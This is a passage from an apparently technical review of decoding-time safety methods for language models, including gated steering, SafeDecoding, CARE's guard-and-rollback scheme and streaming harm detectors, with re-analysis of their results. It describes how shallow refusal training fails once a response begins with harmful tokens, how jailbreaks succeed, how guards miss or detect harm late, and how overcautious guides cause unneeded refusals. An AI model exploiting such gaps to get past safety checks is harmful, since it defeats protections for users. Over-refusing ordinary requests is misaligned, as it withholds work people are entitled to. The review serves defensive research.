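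On toxicity, the method reduced the probability of producing toxic text from 0.41 to 0.05, but perplexity rose about sixfold, from 3.7 to 23.8. Wang and colleagues describe the output as fluent, and some rival methods had higher perplexity, but the increase is still large. They didn't test the same vector at a constant strength on this task, so the results don't show whether varying the strength protected fluency.

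### Does a fixed budget suit safety?

A fixed budget is useful in an experiment because it separates the timing of guidance from its amount. It makes less sense in deployment, where most prompts need no safety guidance and a few need a lot.

Suppose 90% of responses need no steering and the other 10% need it at 60% of their tokens. If all responses are equally long, 6% of all tokens need steering. A gate that steers 6% of every response would interfere with all the harmless ones and give the harmful ones a tenth of the steering they need. A gate that steers only where needed would steer the same total number of tokens.

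CFP is closer to the second kind of gate than the word "budget" suggests, because its threshold meets the budget on average over the calibration prompts. One response can therefore be steered much more than another. The random gate steers roughly the same share of every response, which may be another reason it did worse.

Enforcing the average becomes dangerous when the mix of prompts changes. If harmful prompts rose from 10% to 30% of traffic during an attack, the average need for steering would be 18%. A system that kept adjusting its threshold to hold steering at 6% would then supply only a third of what was needed. Keeping the threshold fixed and letting the amount of steering rise would be safer.

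Calibrating on the wrong prompts can also make a gate steer tokens that don't need it. Eshraghi and colleagues set their toxicity thresholds on prompts where some steering is usually justified. Recalibrating to a 20% budget on ordinary requests would make the gate steer the least aligned fifth of tokens, even if none of them were toxic.

Most safety methods adjust the amount of steering to the prompt. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several besides CAST. AdaSteer varies the strength according to how harmful the prompt appears and how close the model is to refusing, while SafeSwitch turns on refusal steering only when a probe detects a need for it. AlphaSteer learns an input-dependent steering rule, constrained to keep the model useful on harmless requests.

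Limiting the number of steered tokens also saves little compute, since adding a vector takes almost none, and it is a poor way to limit damage to the output, since some tokens tolerate steering much better than others. The *GAPS* experiments instead limit the measured loss of fluency and knowledge, then reduce toxicity as far as that limit allows. This is closer to what safety requires, provided the limit also covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where a mistaken gate would do the most damage.

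## Weighting an unreliable guide instead of switching to it

Most of the gates described so far choose when to guide without checking how good the guide is at that step. This is a particular problem for uncertainty gates, because a step that is hard for the base model may be hard for the guide too. Suppose a base model working through a sum assigns a probability of 0.38 to the correct sign, "−", while its guide assigns 0.35 to "+". Neither model is sure, but Nudging would insert the "+" because the base model's top probability is below 0.4.

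Gan and colleagues' method, BlendIn, replaces this switch with a weighted average of the two models' distributions. They begin their argument for it with the tests of Nudging described earlier, in which pairs that guided more than about 20% of tokens generally did worse.

### Why high intervention rates go with poor results

The pattern is easy to see when two different models guide the same base model. The table shows Nudging's results on full test sets for pretrained Gemma-2-9B, guided by either a 1-billion-parameter Llama model or a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. XSTest contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

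| Test | Llama guide: tokens guided | Llama guide: score | Qwen guide: tokens guided | Qwen guide: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.0% | 59% | 23.5% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 16.6% | 48% | 30.9% | 44% |
| XSTest | 22.9% | 90% | 35.4% | 47% |

The base model and the prompts are the same in each row, so the guide must account for both differences. The gate depends only on the base model's probabilities, so a guide can raise the intervention rate only through the text it adds. This fits the feedback loop that Gan and colleagues propose. But a poor guide could also ruin an answer with its first few tokens and leave the base model uncertain for the rest, even if the later interventions did no further harm. Gan and colleagues themselves call the high rate a symptom of bad suggestions.

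Each correlation is also based on only nine pairs of models, so it has to be stronger than about −0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The pairs share guides and base models, so they are not independent observations, which further weakens the evidence.

A better test changes the intervention rate while keeping both models fixed. Gan and colleagues came close to this when they tested BlendIn's settings with Qwen guiding Llama, one of the worst pairs. They found that more guidance from a poor guide helped a little. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, which makes the gate open more readily, increased the score from 25% to 32% on GSM8K, from 42% to 44% on TruthfulQA and from 50% to 55% on XSTest. The 20% mark isn't a general limit either, since Hu and colleagues got their best results with a value model at intervention rates between 20% and 80%.

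The 15% cap lowers the rate directly. On 100 GSM8K problems, it reduced accuracy for all four pairs tested:

- from 27% to 25% for Qwen guiding Llama
- from 54% to 46% for Qwen guiding Gemma
- from 59% to 55% for Gemma guiding Llama
- from 67% to 58% for Llama guiding Gemma

If too much intervention were the main cause of failure, the cap should have helped at least the two Qwen-guided pairs. The largest loss was in the last pair, which guides only about 10% of tokens on average, though some responses may need much more guidance than that. If the cap applies to the running share of guided tokens, it restricts guidance most at the start of a response, where one guided token among the first six already exceeds 15%.

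### How BlendIn sets the weight

BlendIn keeps Nudging's gate, with a threshold of 0.4. When the gate opens, both models supply a distribution, and the decoder computes the guide's weight:

w = p_G / (p_G + p_B) + 0.1 · B(t_G)

Here p_G and p_B are the top probabilities of the guide and the base model, t_G is the guide's favourite token, and B(t_G) is the base model's probability for that token. The first term favours the more confident model, and the second adds a small bonus when the base model already finds the guide's choice plausible. The decoder limits w to at most 1, then gives each token v a blended probability of

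w · G(v) + (1 − w) · B(v)

where G(v) and B(v) are the two models' probabilities for v. It picks the token with the highest result. If the models come from different families, BlendIn uses only the tokens that both vocabularies contain.

If a guide gives its top token a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives that token 0.2 and its own top token 0.3, the guide's weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) + 0.02 = 0.77. The guide's top token then gets a combined probability of 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.74. The base model's top token gets at most 0.15, so the guide's token is still the more likely one.

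In the example of the two signs, suppose the base model gives "+" a probability of 0.02 and the guide gives "−" 0.2. The weight is 0.35/0.73 + 0.002 = 0.48. "+" gets 0.18 and "−" gets 0.29, so the base model's correct choice, "−", stands. It would stand even if the guide gave "−" zero probability, because "−" would still get 0.20.

Leaving out the small bonus, some algebra shows when the guide's favourite beats the base model's favourite, t_B:

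p_G · (p_G − G(t_B)) > p_B · (p_B − B(t_G))

Each side multiplies a model's confidence by how much it favors its own token over the other model's. Blending can also choose a third token that neither model ranks first, which switching between the models would never do. For example, if the guide gives A 0.50 and C 0.40, while the base model gives B 0.38 and C 0.35, blending picks C.

The rule's weakness is that it measures the guide's confidence, which can be very different from its accuracy. Since the gate opens only when p_B is below 0.4, BlendIn selects any guide token with a probability above about 63%, regardless of the base model's top choice. At those steps, it chooses the same token as plain replacement, even if the guide is wrong.

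Gan and colleagues also tried a filter that accepts the guide's token only if the guide is more confident than the base model and the token is among the base model's likely candidates. With one Gemma model guiding another, the filter scored 41% on GSM8K, compared with 66% for BlendIn. The gap is puzzling because, by the same algebra, the confidence test should usually agree with BlendIn's choice. The second condition probably caused most of the loss by rejecting useful tokens to which the pretrained base model gave low probability.

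### Headline gains and full test sets

Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over Nudging, but these are relative changes measured on samples of 100 items. The table compares scores on these samples with scores on the full test sets. The margins are 95% confidence intervals around the full-set scores.

| Test | Guide and base model | Nudging, 100 items | BlendIn, 100 items | Nudging, full set | BlendIn, full set | Margin |
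|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen, Llama | 27% | 31% | 29% | 29% | ±2.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen, Gemma | 54% | 56% | 50% | 50% | ±2.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama, Gemma | 67% | 67% | 59% | 59% | ±2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen, Llama | 48% | 50% | 46% | 47% | ±3.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen, Gemma | 40% | 42% | 44% | 44% | ±3.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama, Gemma | 47% | 49% | 48% | 48% | ±3.4 |
| XSTest | Qwen, Llama | 3% | 4% | 52% | 54% | ±6.2 |
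| XSTest | Qwen, Gemma | 2% | 2% | 47% | 48% | ±6.2 |
| XSTest | Llama, Gemma | 10% | 15% | 90% | 90% | ±3.7 |

The reported 33% relative gain for Qwen guiding Llama on XSTest is one extra answer out of 100. The 50% gain is five extra answers, and it disappears on the full set. All the full-set changes are at most 2 percentage points and well within the margins of error. Because both methods answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would be more sensitive than comparing separate intervals. Even so, the margins on XSTest imply about 250 prompts, so the largest gain there is only about five answers.

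The two sets of XSTest scores cannot come from the same scoring method. If Llama guiding Gemma gets 90% of the full set's 450 prompts right, it fails on at most 45, so a sample of 100 could not contain 90 failures. Even the aligned versions of the base models scored only 14% and 15% on the sample, so its scoring was probably faulty or extremely strict.

The scores for the default settings show a second mismatch. Qwen guiding Llama scores 29% on GSM8K, 47% on TruthfulQA and 54% on XSTest in the full-set results, but 12%, 30% and 52% in the sensitivity tests, which use the same pair, full sets and defaults. Greedy decoding should give the same answers each time, so chance can't explain the 17-point gaps on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

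The full-set figures look more believable because GSM8K accuracy then rises from 25% to 29% to 32% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5. With the other figure, accuracy would fall to 12% at 0.4 before rising again. However, a fixed guide weight of 0.7 also scored 12%, compared with 28% at a weight of 0.5, so the method could really be this sensitive to its settings. If the lower figure for the 0.4 threshold is right, BlendIn does much worse than Nudging on this pair.

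On the 100 TruthfulQA items, Llama did better with no guide than with either Nudging or BlendIn. It scored 58% alone, but with the Qwen guide it scored 48% under Nudging and 50% under BlendIn, so blending recovered only two of the ten points lost to guidance. With the other two guides, it scored no higher than 51%.

### A confident guide outside its field

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested BlendIn in a harder setting by pairing specialised base models with general-purpose guides. Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, scored 79.0% on GSM8K without a guide. Guides from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families lowered this to about 76%, but Qwen3-8B lowered it to 27.7%.

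The Qwen guide did not make Mathstral much worse at mathematics. In 84.8% of the responses marked wrong, the correct number appeared somewhere in the text, but the response had continued past its natural end and the scoring program took a different number from the extra text. If every response containing the correct number is counted as correct, accuracy is 89% with the guide and 90.5% without it. That count is generous, but it suggests that nearly all the lost accuracy came from failing to stop.

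Gan and colleagues attribute the failure to the guide overriding the base model when it would have ended the response. With a threshold of 0.4, this shouldn't happen when the base model is confident about stopping, because the gate would stay closed. Their measure counts outputs in which generation continues after a stop token, so the decoder may also have mishandled some of those tokens. They argue that no adjustment to token-level guidance can solve the problem, but an easy fix to try first would be to end the response whenever the base model's most likely next token is a stop token.

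BlendIn did not improve safety either. With guides from the same family as each base model, it matched the unguided scores on all three safety tests, with 18% insecure code, 92% safe responses on XSTest and 99% refusals of unsafe medical requests. Nudging did slightly better on each, with 17%, 95% and 100%. Giving an unreliable guide less weight also reduces the benefit when the guide is right.

### Reading the guide's own certainty

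Both of those papers use full language models as guides. A much smaller guide may provide no useful signal at most steps. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, studied a network of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a larger model proposes. With two options, the maximum entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The guide's entropy was close to this limit on most tokens, for both ordinary and harmful requests. Guidance applied at every step therefore acts on many decisions where the guide gives accepting and rejecting nearly equal probability.

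Their method, TUSA, measures the guide's certainty as ln 2 minus its entropy. A guide that favours rejection by 60 to 40 has a certainty of 0.02, while one that favours it by 90 to 10 has a certainty of 0.37. TUSA multiplies the certainty by a score for how rare the proposed token is in ordinary text. The gate opens when the product is high compared with its average over recent tokens. If the guide then rejects the token, the decoder tries the next most likely one.

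Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with always-on guidance on five Mistral and Llama models, reporting the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. TUSA's largest gain on a safety test was 15.6%, for Mistral-7B-v0.1, which combines a 36.2% gain in helpfulness with a 5.5% loss in harmlessness. Across three safety tests, TUSA was less harmless than always-on guidance in eight of nine cases for the Mistral models, but more harmless in five of six for the Llama models. For Mistral, then, ignoring an uncertain guide mostly traded some safety for helpfulness.

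Using TUSA to choose which steps to guide beat guiding the same number of random tokens by an average of 6.0% to 12.2% on the three tests. Using the guide's certainty alone, without the rarity score, improved on always-on guidance by only zero to 4.5% at the six settings tested, compared with 4.5% to 11% for the full method.

The rarity score directs guidance toward rare words like "trafficking" and away from common ones, even when a common word determines the answer, as "Yes" or "No" does for the pill question.

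### Strength that follows the base model's uncertainty

TUSA is still a switch, because its guide either gets a say or doesn't. A graded rule can instead vary the strength of guidance continuously, usually with the base model's uncertainty. The clearest comparison with a fixed strength comes from reasoning tasks. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, worked with models that run the same block of layers several times before predicting each token. Their method, LoopCD, uses the prediction after the first pass as a weak reference and steers away from it:

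guided logit = final logit + ω · (final logit − first-pass logit)

The strength ω is either fixed or depends on the gap between the two most likely tokens, whose probabilities are p₁ and p₂:

ω = ω_max · [1 − (p₁ − p₂)]

For the pill question, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, this gives 70% of the maximum strength. The uncertainty gates described earlier would have left that step unguided, so a graded rule avoids some of the errors caused by a sharp cutoff. Like those gates, it still sometimes gives the most guidance to the wrong steps. It applies full strength when two synonyms are equally likely, but only 10% when a harmful token has a probability of 0.95 and a safe one has 0.05.

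On three mathematics benchmarks, the graded rule raised the average accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking by 7.3 points, compared with 6.7 for a fixed strength. For a smaller Ouro model, the gains were 6.2 and 5.3 points. The graded rule also had the higher average in six of seven multiple-choice settings, though usually by less than half a point, and in three of five coding settings. Most of the benefit therefore came from the guidance itself, and varying its strength added a small, fairly consistent gain.

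Grading the guidance made its strength easier to set. When the models generated text, fixed guidance worked only at strengths of about 0.2 to 0.3, because early changes compounded and stronger guidance caused steep losses. With the graded rule, maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0 still improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues also used a fixed strength on multiple-choice questions, which they grouped by the model's confidence. Guidance added 6.4 to 13.3 points on the least confident fifth for four models, and at most 0.4 on the most confident fifth. Reducing the strength at confident steps therefore loses almost nothing on multiple-choice questions, and in longer text it leaves fewer chances for error.

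Steering vectors can use the same idea. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steer a model toward reasoning steps that a judge considered useful. Before each new step, they compare the next-token entropy with values collected from 200 practice problems. If it is above the 80th percentile, they add a steering vector throughout the step, with a strength equal to the percentile (0.9 at the 90th percentile). Using percentiles avoids the tiny values that gave entropy so little effect in Wang and colleagues' token-aware method.

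On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 70.8% to 76.7%. Zhang and colleagues found that removing either the gate or the graded strength lowered the share of problems solved within four attempts, averaged over nine benchmarks. Choosing a vector to suit the current reasoning mattered more than either. The result gives little evidence about grading over a wide range, because the gate opens only above the 80th percentile, which limits the strength to between 0.8 and 1.0.

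Both methods give the guide more influence when the base model is uncertain. That is reasonable when the guidance comes from the model's own computations or from vectors tested on similar problems, but it doesn't protect against a bad guide. CREST, the alternative to BlendIn in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, bases the strength of guidance on signs of harm instead. It compares the activations from a short unguided opening with those from safe and unsafe examples. If the apparent danger is below a threshold, CREST doesn't steer. At the threshold it steers at half the maximum strength, and the strength rises as the opening looks more dangerous. CREST reduced insecure code from 18% to 14% and changed accuracy on coding, mathematics and medical questions by at most about one point. Gan and colleagues did not test it against a constant strength, so varying the strength may not explain the improvement.

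### When a graded weight should beat a switch

The value-guidance payoff shows how much grading could gain in principle. As before, assume that the guide's errors are uncorrelated with the true values, and let ρ be the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true values. If the decoder applies a strength μ while the payoff uses λ, the gain at low strength is about

μ · Var(V) − (μ² / 2λ) · (1 + ρ) · Var(V)

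The first term is the improvement in expected value, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the base model, which grows with the guide's errors. The best strength is μ = λ / (1 + ρ). The table gives the gain as a share of what an error-free guide would achieve.

| Error variance relative to true variance (ρ) | Best strength | Gain at best strength | Gain at full strength | Gain with an ideal on-off switch |
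|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80λ | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.50λ | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.20λ | 20% | −300% | 0% |

With a good guide, a graded weight improves very little on a switch. Its advantage is largest when the guide's errors are about as large as the real differences between tokens. Guiding at full strength then gains nothing, but half strength still captures half of the possible benefit. With a very poor guide, the remaining gain may not justify the computation. A graded weight also needs a reasonable estimate of ρ at each step, and a model's confidence is a questionable substitute for that estimate.

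The calculation assumes that the guide is right on average. If the guide consistently raises the probability of the wrong tokens, any positive weight does harm. A confident guide can do this throughout a subject it models poorly, so its weight should depend on how it has performed on similar prompts, as in learning to defer. Where it has done worse than the base model, switching it off is better than weighting it.

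Grading also works badly when a compromise between two tokens is unsafe. Suppose the guide for the pill question gives "No" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" 0.05, while the base model gives "Yes" 0.60. A decoder that samples from an equal blend will open with "Yes" 32.5% of the time. Switching to the guide reduces this to 5%, and a hard filter with accurate scores reduces it to zero. BlendIn avoids the randomness by always taking the most likely blended token, but its graded weight then only affects which single token it picks. Grading is more useful for tone, style or the direction of a long argument, where a partial shift is often an improvement and a later step can still correct a mistake.

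## Guiding early, stepping in late and going back

The position of a mistake affects whether a later step can correct it. Opening the pill answer with "No" can prevent the bad advice, but if the "No" comes three sentences later, the advice is still there. Some methods therefore guide only the opening of a response and let the base model write the rest. Others let the base model write from the start, check the text as it appears, and go back to rewrite part of it when the check finds a problem.

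### How much the opening settles

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how a few opening words affect how often a model's responses are harmful. They gave the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI to two pretrained models with no alignment training and started each response with a fixed phrase. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

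| Model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

If V is the chance of a harmless response, the longest phrase raises it from 0.31 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B. Perfect guidance at every later token could then add only another 0.02. On openly harmful requests, guidance can improve V most in the first few tokens.

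Alignment training seems to rely on the same effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues also compared aligned and pretrained models along harmful answers written by another model, and found that the KL divergence between their next-token distributions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues had seen differences shrink along an aligned model's own answers, where there is less and less reason for the two models' predictions to differ. The answers Qi and colleagues used were harmful throughout, so a well-protected model's predictions should stay different from the pretrained model's.

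Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, but if the first token appears anyway, the model still completes the answer 90% of the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to the training data. People rarely write examples in which an answer starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would write after one. Protection confined to the opening fails whenever something, such as unusual sampling settings, gets the response past the opening without a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when its response began with five tokens of a harmful answer,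 and 57.0% of the time when it began with 40.

Training can extend protection further into the response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change with a different training method. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. A base model trained this way needs less late guidance, so a gate tuned on an older model could step in too often.

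### Guiding two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, guide only the first two tokens. Their guide is a copy of the base model, fine-tuned on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each of the two steps, the decoder goes down both models' rankings until at least five tokens appear in both, then scores each shared token v by

π(v) + α · [E(v) − π(v)]

where π is the base model's distribution, E is the guide's, and α is 3. The decoder takes the token with the highest score. From the third token on, the base model writes alone.

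Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" (as in "I cannot") 0.05, while the guide gives them 0.10 and 0.80. With α at 3, the scores are −1.30 and 2.30, so the response opens with a refusal. On a harmless request with the same base probabilities, the guide might give "Sure" 0.70 and "I" 0.20. Both scores are then 0.50, even though both models give "Sure" a much higher probability. At this α, a slightly overcautious guide can cause an unnecessary refusal.

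The tests covered five models, including Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training. Six kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's alignment, succeeded 40% to 100% of the time on Vicuna without guidance and at most 9% of the time with it. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2-7B-Chat's fell from 6.38 to 6.07. Time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama. Xu, Jiang and colleagues chose not to guide every step because that could make answers too conservative and take much more computation. On Vicuna, guiding more than two tokens made little difference.

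The success rates come from a crude check that counts a response as safe if it contains a standard refusal phrase. A response that refuses and then complies would pass, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that 31 of 250 responses did this. GPT-4's harm ratings for the guided Vicuna averaged no more than 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most of the improvement is probably real. But guidance limited to two tokens can't correct a response that starts complying in its third sentence. The positional gate in the comparison with entropy had a similar limit.

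### Drafting a longer opening

Two tokens can start a refusal but can't show a pretrained model how to organise a helpful answer. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer opening. In its weak-to-strong decoding, a small aligned model called Pilot-3B drafts up to 512 tokens, and a pretrained model with 27 or 70 billion parameters takes over partway through.

The base model reads the draft and records the probability it would have given each token. The handover comes at the first position i where the geometric mean of the last six probabilities reaches 0.8:

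(p_{i−5} · p_{i−4} · … · p_i)^(1/6) ≥ 0.8

If the last six tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.60, their geometric mean is 0.81, so the base model would take over even though the most recent token had a probability of only 0.60. If five of the tokens have a probability of 1 and the other has 0.20, the mean is 0.76, so a single unlikely token can delay the handover until that token is no longer among the last six.

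This is close to the reverse of Nudging's rule. Once the base model is confident, it writes the rest of the response. Confidence about six tokens doesn't show that the rest will be acceptable, because a stock phrase could also produce that confidence. In a sample of 100 responses from Llama-3-70B, 57% of handovers came inside a detailed answer and 33% came during the analysis of the question.

The table shows win rates on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and accuracy on GSM8K, all in percent.

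| Base model | Harmless, alone | Harmless, with draft | AlpacaEval 2, alone | AlpacaEval 2, with draft | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 47.0 | 98.2 | 2.5 | 20.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.7 | 98.5 | 2.5 | 23.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38.4 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 |

These gains don't all come from a good start. Responses in the harmlessness test were limited to 512 tokens, the same limit as the draft, so Pilot-3B could have written some of them in full. The main comparison doesn't include Pilot-3B writing alone. Stricter handover rules, which leave more of the answer to Pilot-3B, greatly improved AlpacaEval 2 scores, which also suggests that its own text contributed a lot.

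The mathematics results separate the two contributions better because the handover came early on most problems. With Gemma-2-2B as the base model, the pair scored 39.1% on GSM8K, compared with 33.6% for Gemma alone and 77.3% for Pilot-3B alone. The opening can get a model to work through a problem, but the model still needs the skill to finish it.

In a test on 20 prompts, drafting took 0.84 to 1.03 times as long per token as the base model alone, while ARGS took 2.1 to 2.8 times as long.

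### Checking the text and going back

Opening guidance has to act before the base model has shown whether it needs any. CARE, the method that Hu, Huang and colleagues built after their pilot study of contrastive decoding, waits for evidence:

1. The base model writes without guidance. The system keeps the latest b tokens in a hidden buffer, so the reader sees only the text before them.
2. After every b/2 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole response so far, including the hidden part, and classifies it as safe or unsafe.
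3. If the response is unsafe, the system deletes the buffer and returns the base model to the point where the buffer began.
4. The base model reads the request and its own flagged response, and writes a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This goes into the new buffer, and the model continues from there.
5. The guard checks the new text. If it is still unsafe after N attempts, the system stops trying and generation goes on.

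The fourth step, which they call introspection, rewrites the deleted text. They also tried contrastive decoding, ARGS and plain resampling in its place after the rollback. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prompts came from BeaverTails, and the main settings were b = 40 and N = 5. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
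|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding at every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Contrastive decoding after rollback | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| ARGS at every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| ARGS after rollback | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Resampling after rollback | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Introspection after rollback | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Both older methods became safer and less damaging when they acted only after a rollback. Rollback alone did little. Resampling left 10.06% of responses harmful, compared with 12.28% for the unguided model in the pilot study. A model that returns to the same prefix with the same probabilities will often repeat its mistake. Introspection matched contrastive decoding on safety and gave better answers. Both parts of its prompt helped. The opening phrase alone left 6.09% of responses harmful, and the instruction alone left 5.79%.

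CARE's evaluation used the same classifier as the guard and as the final judge of harm, so its safety figures may overstate how safe the outputs are. Any harmful output that the classifier misses gets past the guard and then counts as safe, though an independent judge might catch it.

CARE also leaves visible traces in the response. In one example, a user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives, and the response breaks off three times to apologise for what it has just written. A sudden apology for deleted text is confusing, and it would be especially odd after a false alarm.

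### A 40-token buffer at work

Suppose the base model writes 50 tokens per second and its response turns harmful at token 85. The reader waits 0.8 seconds while the first 40 tokens fill the buffer. After that, the oldest hidden token appears on the screen each time the model writes a new one. The guard checks the response every 20 tokens.

| Guard checks at token | Harmful tokens written | Hidden tokens | Harmful tokens already shown |
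|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 61–100 | 0 |
| 120 | 36 | 81–120 | 0 |
| 140 | 56 | 101–140 | 16 |

If the guard flags the response at token 100, the system deletes tokens 61 to 100, of which the first 24 were harmless. The reader keeps the first 60 tokens and waits another 0.8 seconds for the buffer to refill. CARE measures waiting as b · (1 + r), where b is the buffer size in tokens and r is the number of rewrites, so this response counts as 40 × 2 = 80 tokens.

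If the guard flags the harmful text only at token 140, the rollback stops at token 100. The reader has already seen 16 harmful tokens, and the base model has to continue from them. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models often fail in this situation. The guard therefore has only two chances to remove all the harmful text, and at the first it may have only one or two harmful tokens to judge.

By the same formula, CARE's average wait of 57.06 tokens corresponds to 0.43 rewrites per response. The formula leaves out the guard's running time, so the real delay would be longer. A harmless 300-token response requires 15 checks by a 13-billion-parameter guard, nearly twice the size of the base model.

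Larger buffers improved safety more than extra attempts did. With a small buffer, extra attempts stopped helping once the share of harmful responses had fallen to about 4.5%. Larger buffers lowered it to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Hu, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to looking further ahead with a larger buffer. But the largest buffer held 60 tokens, so a wait of 120 means at least one rewrite per response on average, more than twice as many as in the main experiment. Some of the improvement may have come from interrupting more responses.

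They also tried a simpler version that goes back once and then guides every remaining token, with no further checks. With full-strength contrastive decoding, this reduced harmful responses from 4.57% to 3.54% but also lowered quality from 49.63 to 45.41. The reported wait was about 40 tokens. That seems to leave out the refill, since any response with a rollback should count as 80.

### Why late steering needs a rollback

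Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, tested an activation-steering method called FASB with and without rollback, a comparison that was not run for CARE. They trained small probes on the attention heads of LLaMA2-7B-Chat to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and kept the 24 heads whose probes were most accurate. After each token, FASB averages these probes' estimates into a probability p that the answer has gone wrong. If p is above a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and rewrites them while steering those heads toward truthfulness. The steering continues for the rest of the answer, with a strength proportional to p.

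The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, where the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Steering every answer at one strength | 76.1% |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | 72.6% |
| FASB without going back | 62.1% |
| FASB | 80.6% |
| FASB with one strength for all flagged answers | 82.1% |

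Without the rollback, steering after detecting a problem was worse than not steering at all. Going back ten tokens added 18 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after the deviation comes too late, and the result fits that explanation well. But TruthfulQA answers are usually a sentence or two long, so ten tokens can be much of the answer. In longer text, a mistake may begin well before the last ten tokens.

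Deciding from the question alone was also worse than waiting for some of the answer. The probes gave most questions a truthfulness probability between 0.3 and 0.5, too narrow a range to identify the ones the model would answer falsely. A harmful request is often recognizable on its own, but an ordinary question rarely contains signs that the model is about to answer it falsely.

With FASB, truthful answers rose from 66.8% to 93.9%, but informative ones fell from 99.5% to 85.8%. Scores also dropped sharply at a threshold of 0.6, more likely because of missed interventions than excessive ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that excessive intervention may be the cause, but under their rule FASB intervenes less often at higher thresholds.

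### How soon streaming guards notice harm

The buffer has to be longer than the guard's delay in detecting harm. CARE's guard rereads the whole response at every check, but newer streaming guards score each token as the model writes it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels tokens safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label covers content whose safety depends on context or policy, so developers can choose how to treat it.

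*Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares its own guard, ToRA, with Qwen3Guard's streaming version and a guard called SingProbe on 813 unsafe responses. Delay is the number of tokens between the start of the unsafe text and the alarm.

| Measure | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught, 5% false alarms | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay, 5% false alarms | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
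| Median delay, 1% false alarms | 8.3 tokens | 17 tokens | 12 tokens |

All these medians fit within a 40-token buffer, so CARE's buffer would usually hide from users the harm that these guards detect. FASB's ten-token step would be too short for Qwen3Guard's median delay at a 1% false-alarm rate. The medians don't show how late the slowest detections came, and at a 5% false-alarm rate even the best guard missed about one unsafe response in seven.

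A guard can also catch harm reliably but late. In a trial run, ToRA's developers left out the training labels that mark where harm begins. The guard still caught 85.0% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-alarm rate, but with a median delay of 25 tokens. The ranking of guards isn't settled either, since SingProbe did best on a second benchmark. SingProbe may have had an advantage there, because the same language model labelled both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data.

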